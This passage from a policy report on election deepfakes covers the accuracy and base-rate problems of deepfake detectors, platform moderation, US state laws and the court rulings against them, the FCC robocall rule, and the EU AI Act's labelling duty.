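When a file has no usable provenance data, a detector has to judge the content itself. General-purpose detectors are trained on collections of real and fake files, then estimate which kind a new file resembles. They tend to do well on fakes like those in the collection, but outside the laboratory they are used on output from newer generators, clips with background noise, and clips that several apps have compressed in turn. Nuria Chandra and colleagues measured the difference in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), using material that circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, open-source detectors scored 45 to 50 percent lower than on older test collections. Commercial detectors did better, though not as well as human forensic analysts. Generators and detectors have changed since then, so the exact figures are out of date, but a detector's advertised accuracy is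 still a poor guide to its performance on a clip from somebody's phone.

AI companies can more easily detect content from their own products, since they can look for a watermark they inserted. Their detectors should be close to perfect. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication about online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS examined thirteen companies. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, despite the new laws. Among the rest, only one detector identified every test image from its own company's generator, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*.

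When fakes are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more genuine clips than fake ones. If a platform scans 100,000 political clips, of which 1,000 are fake, a detector that catches 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the genuine clips will flag 900 fakes and 4,950 genuine clips.

- Of the 1,000 fakes, it flags 900 and misses 100.
- Of the 99,000 genuine clips, it flags 4,950.
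- That makes 5,850 alarms, and 900 divided by 5,850 is about 15 percent.

Roughly 85 percent of the detector's alarms are wrong, even though it catches 90 percent of fakes, because it also flags 5 percent of genuine clips, which are far more numerous. Automatically removing every flagged clip would take down more than five genuine clips for every fake. It would also increase the liar's dividend, because thousands of politicians and activists could truthfully say that software had flagged a real recording of them.

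A larger share of alarms would be right if the detector wrongly flagged fewer genuine clips, or if it were used on fewer, more suspicious clips. If it wrongly flagged only 0.5 percent of genuine clips, there would be 495 false alarms and about 65 percent of all alarms would be right. If a newsroom used the original detector on 1,000 doubtful clips, half of them fake, the detector would flag 450 fakes and 25 genuine clips, so about 95 percent of its alarms would be right. For now, detectors are therefore much more useful to a fact-checker examining a specific clip than to a platform scanning everything.

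A detector's answer may be correct and still not help against disinformation. In the Bulletin article *Meme Warfare*, Yankoski, Scheirer and Weninger (2021) argued that crude manipulations and simple misrepresentations can be far more effective than sophisticated deepfakes. Their example was a viral video from a 2020 debate in which a crease in Biden's shirt looked like a wire. A perfect detector would have classified the video as genuine, and people who believed the story could have cited that result. AI fakes have become far more common since 2021, but detecting them still doesn't address genuine footage that is misrepresented.

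### Platform moderation

The big platforms have been leaving decisions about what to do with fakes to their users. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end its partnerships with professional fact-checkers in the United States. It replaced them with Community Notes, a system that X already used. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and a note becomes public only when people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Under the old program, Meta reduced the reach of posts that fact-checkers rated false, but it does not do that for posts with notes.

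A partisan viewer may trust a note more than other corrections because people from both sides approved it. But a post can go viral long before opponents agree on a note, especially when the fake is about a candidate in the last week of a campaign. Volunteers are also less able than professional fact-checkers to authenticate audio such as the Indian candidate's recording.

Before the 2024 elections, technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the Munich Security Conference, promising to limit the harm that AI could do to elections. By August 2026 the accord's website seemed to have disappeared, Norden told Hendrix, and he knew of no recent reporting on how the companies were keeping their promises. He thinks the changed political climate relieved them of the pressure to keep them. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote to the companies in March 2026 to recommend new measures.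 At the same time, the companies were defending themselves against accusations from the right that their models are biased against conservatives, according to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*.

Some newer defenses rely on the person depicted to find or disprove a fake. Glueck reported in *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* that YouTube announced a pilot program in 2026 to help candidates and others find videos that use AI versions of their likeness. Some politicians now record every event they attend so that they can prove what they said. Both measures are sensible for a well-funded Senate campaign, but they do little for a county election office, where the fake may not show a candidate at all. According to Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning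 Technology*, the Los Angeles County registrar reported that someone used AI during the June primary to alter public footage of ballot counting in support of fraud claims.

### American law and the free speech objection

The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 26 states with laws on political deepfakes in December 2025 and 31 by June 2026. Curi and Deehan (2026), in *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind*, counted 29 in August, perhaps because they defined such laws differently. In Massachusetts, House bills had stalled in the Senate.

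Of the 31 states with these laws, 28 require disclosure, and many of those allow a fabricated ad to stay in circulation as long as it carries a warning. Only Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit certain election deepfakes even with a label, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). The Schumer video, which had a small label in the corner, shows that a disclosure rule may change little.

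California went further in 2024. One law barred people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive election content, and another required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with a cloned voice of Harris, sued, as did X and the satirical site The Babylon Bee. In August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, struck down both laws. He held that the distribution ban violated the First Amendment and that the platform law conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The Section 230 ruling means that a state may be unable to make platforms police deepfakes, however carefully it defines them.

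Mills (2026), in *Deepfake Laws Fracture as AI Giants Pledge Self-Regulation*, lists California, Hawaii and Montana as states whose laws federal courts have struck down on First Amendment grounds. That overstates the Montana ruling, which was preliminary. In September 2026 a judge found the state's law *likely* unconstitutional, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). The Montana case may still matter more to other states than California's, because Montana only required a disclaimer. Its law covered negative political ads, and a rule that also covered flattering AI ads would be easier to defend as neutral.

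The free speech objection starts from American law, which widely protects political speech, including much that is false, on the theory that voters, not officials, should judge it. A ban on deceptive deepfakes requires an official, who may belong to one of the parties, to decide what is deceptive. Satire is especially vulnerable to such a ban. Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the California laws, has since posted AI videos portraying Vance as a cartoonish oaf. Powers Gardner and Cleland add that if a law defines AI narrowly, a liar can switch to another tool, and if it defines AI broadly, it may cover ordinary photo editing. They want legislators to punish narrow forms of election deception, regardless of the technology used.

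Supporters of regulation can reply that a deepfake uses a real person's face to fabricate evidence, which goes beyond stating a false opinion about a candidate. This resembles defamation or fraud, and the law already restricts both. The usual remedy of answering bad speech with more speech also works badly when the fake appears the night before the vote. Supporters can add that a disclosure rule doesn't require anyone to remove content.

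This reply is strong for a realistic fake confession or a cloned voice that tells people not to vote, but weak for obvious parody. The California laws tried to cover too many of the cases in between. Punishing only narrowly defined deception seems the better approach, but such a law would probably not cover the Schumer video, which used real words and carried a label, or the altered picture of Levy Armstrong, who was not a candidate. Courts also work slowly, so even under a well-written law, penalties will often come long after the election.

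The clearest federal rule covers phone calls. After the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI voices count as "artificial" under an existing robocall law, so callers generally need the recipient's consent. Because the rule depends on consent, officials don't have to judge whether a message is true, which avoids much of the free speech problem. The commission has also considered rules for deepfakes in television and radio ads. Congress has banned non-consensual sexual images, including AI forgeries, but as of mid-2026 neither chamber had considered a bill on any other kind of AI image, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag*.

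### The European Union's labelling duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, regulates both the companies that make AI tools and those who use them professionally. Developers must put machine-readable marks on AI output. Professional users must disclose a deepfake by the time people first see it, with a label that needs no special software, so the developer's hidden mark isn't enough. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that obvious satire needs only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

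Systems already on the market before August had until December 2, 2026, to comply with the marking rule. That deadline has now passed, as iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported, but it is too early to tell how well companies are complying. The EU's definition of a deepfake is wider than the usual one because it covers realistic places, objects and events as well as people. The altered ballot-counting footage from Los Angeles would therefore probably have needed a label if a professional organization had made it in Europe.

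The exceptions are large, however. A private person who makes a deepfake and posts it on social media is outside the Act, unless the activity is professional or regularly earns money. People and companies that only pass on someone else's AI content, without control over the system that made it, don't count as users under the Act either, according to William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*. A European party that released a fake recording of an opponent would have to label it, but Article 50 would not require a label from a private supporter who made the same recording or from friends who forwarded it. This could happen with a fake like the Slovak one of 2023.
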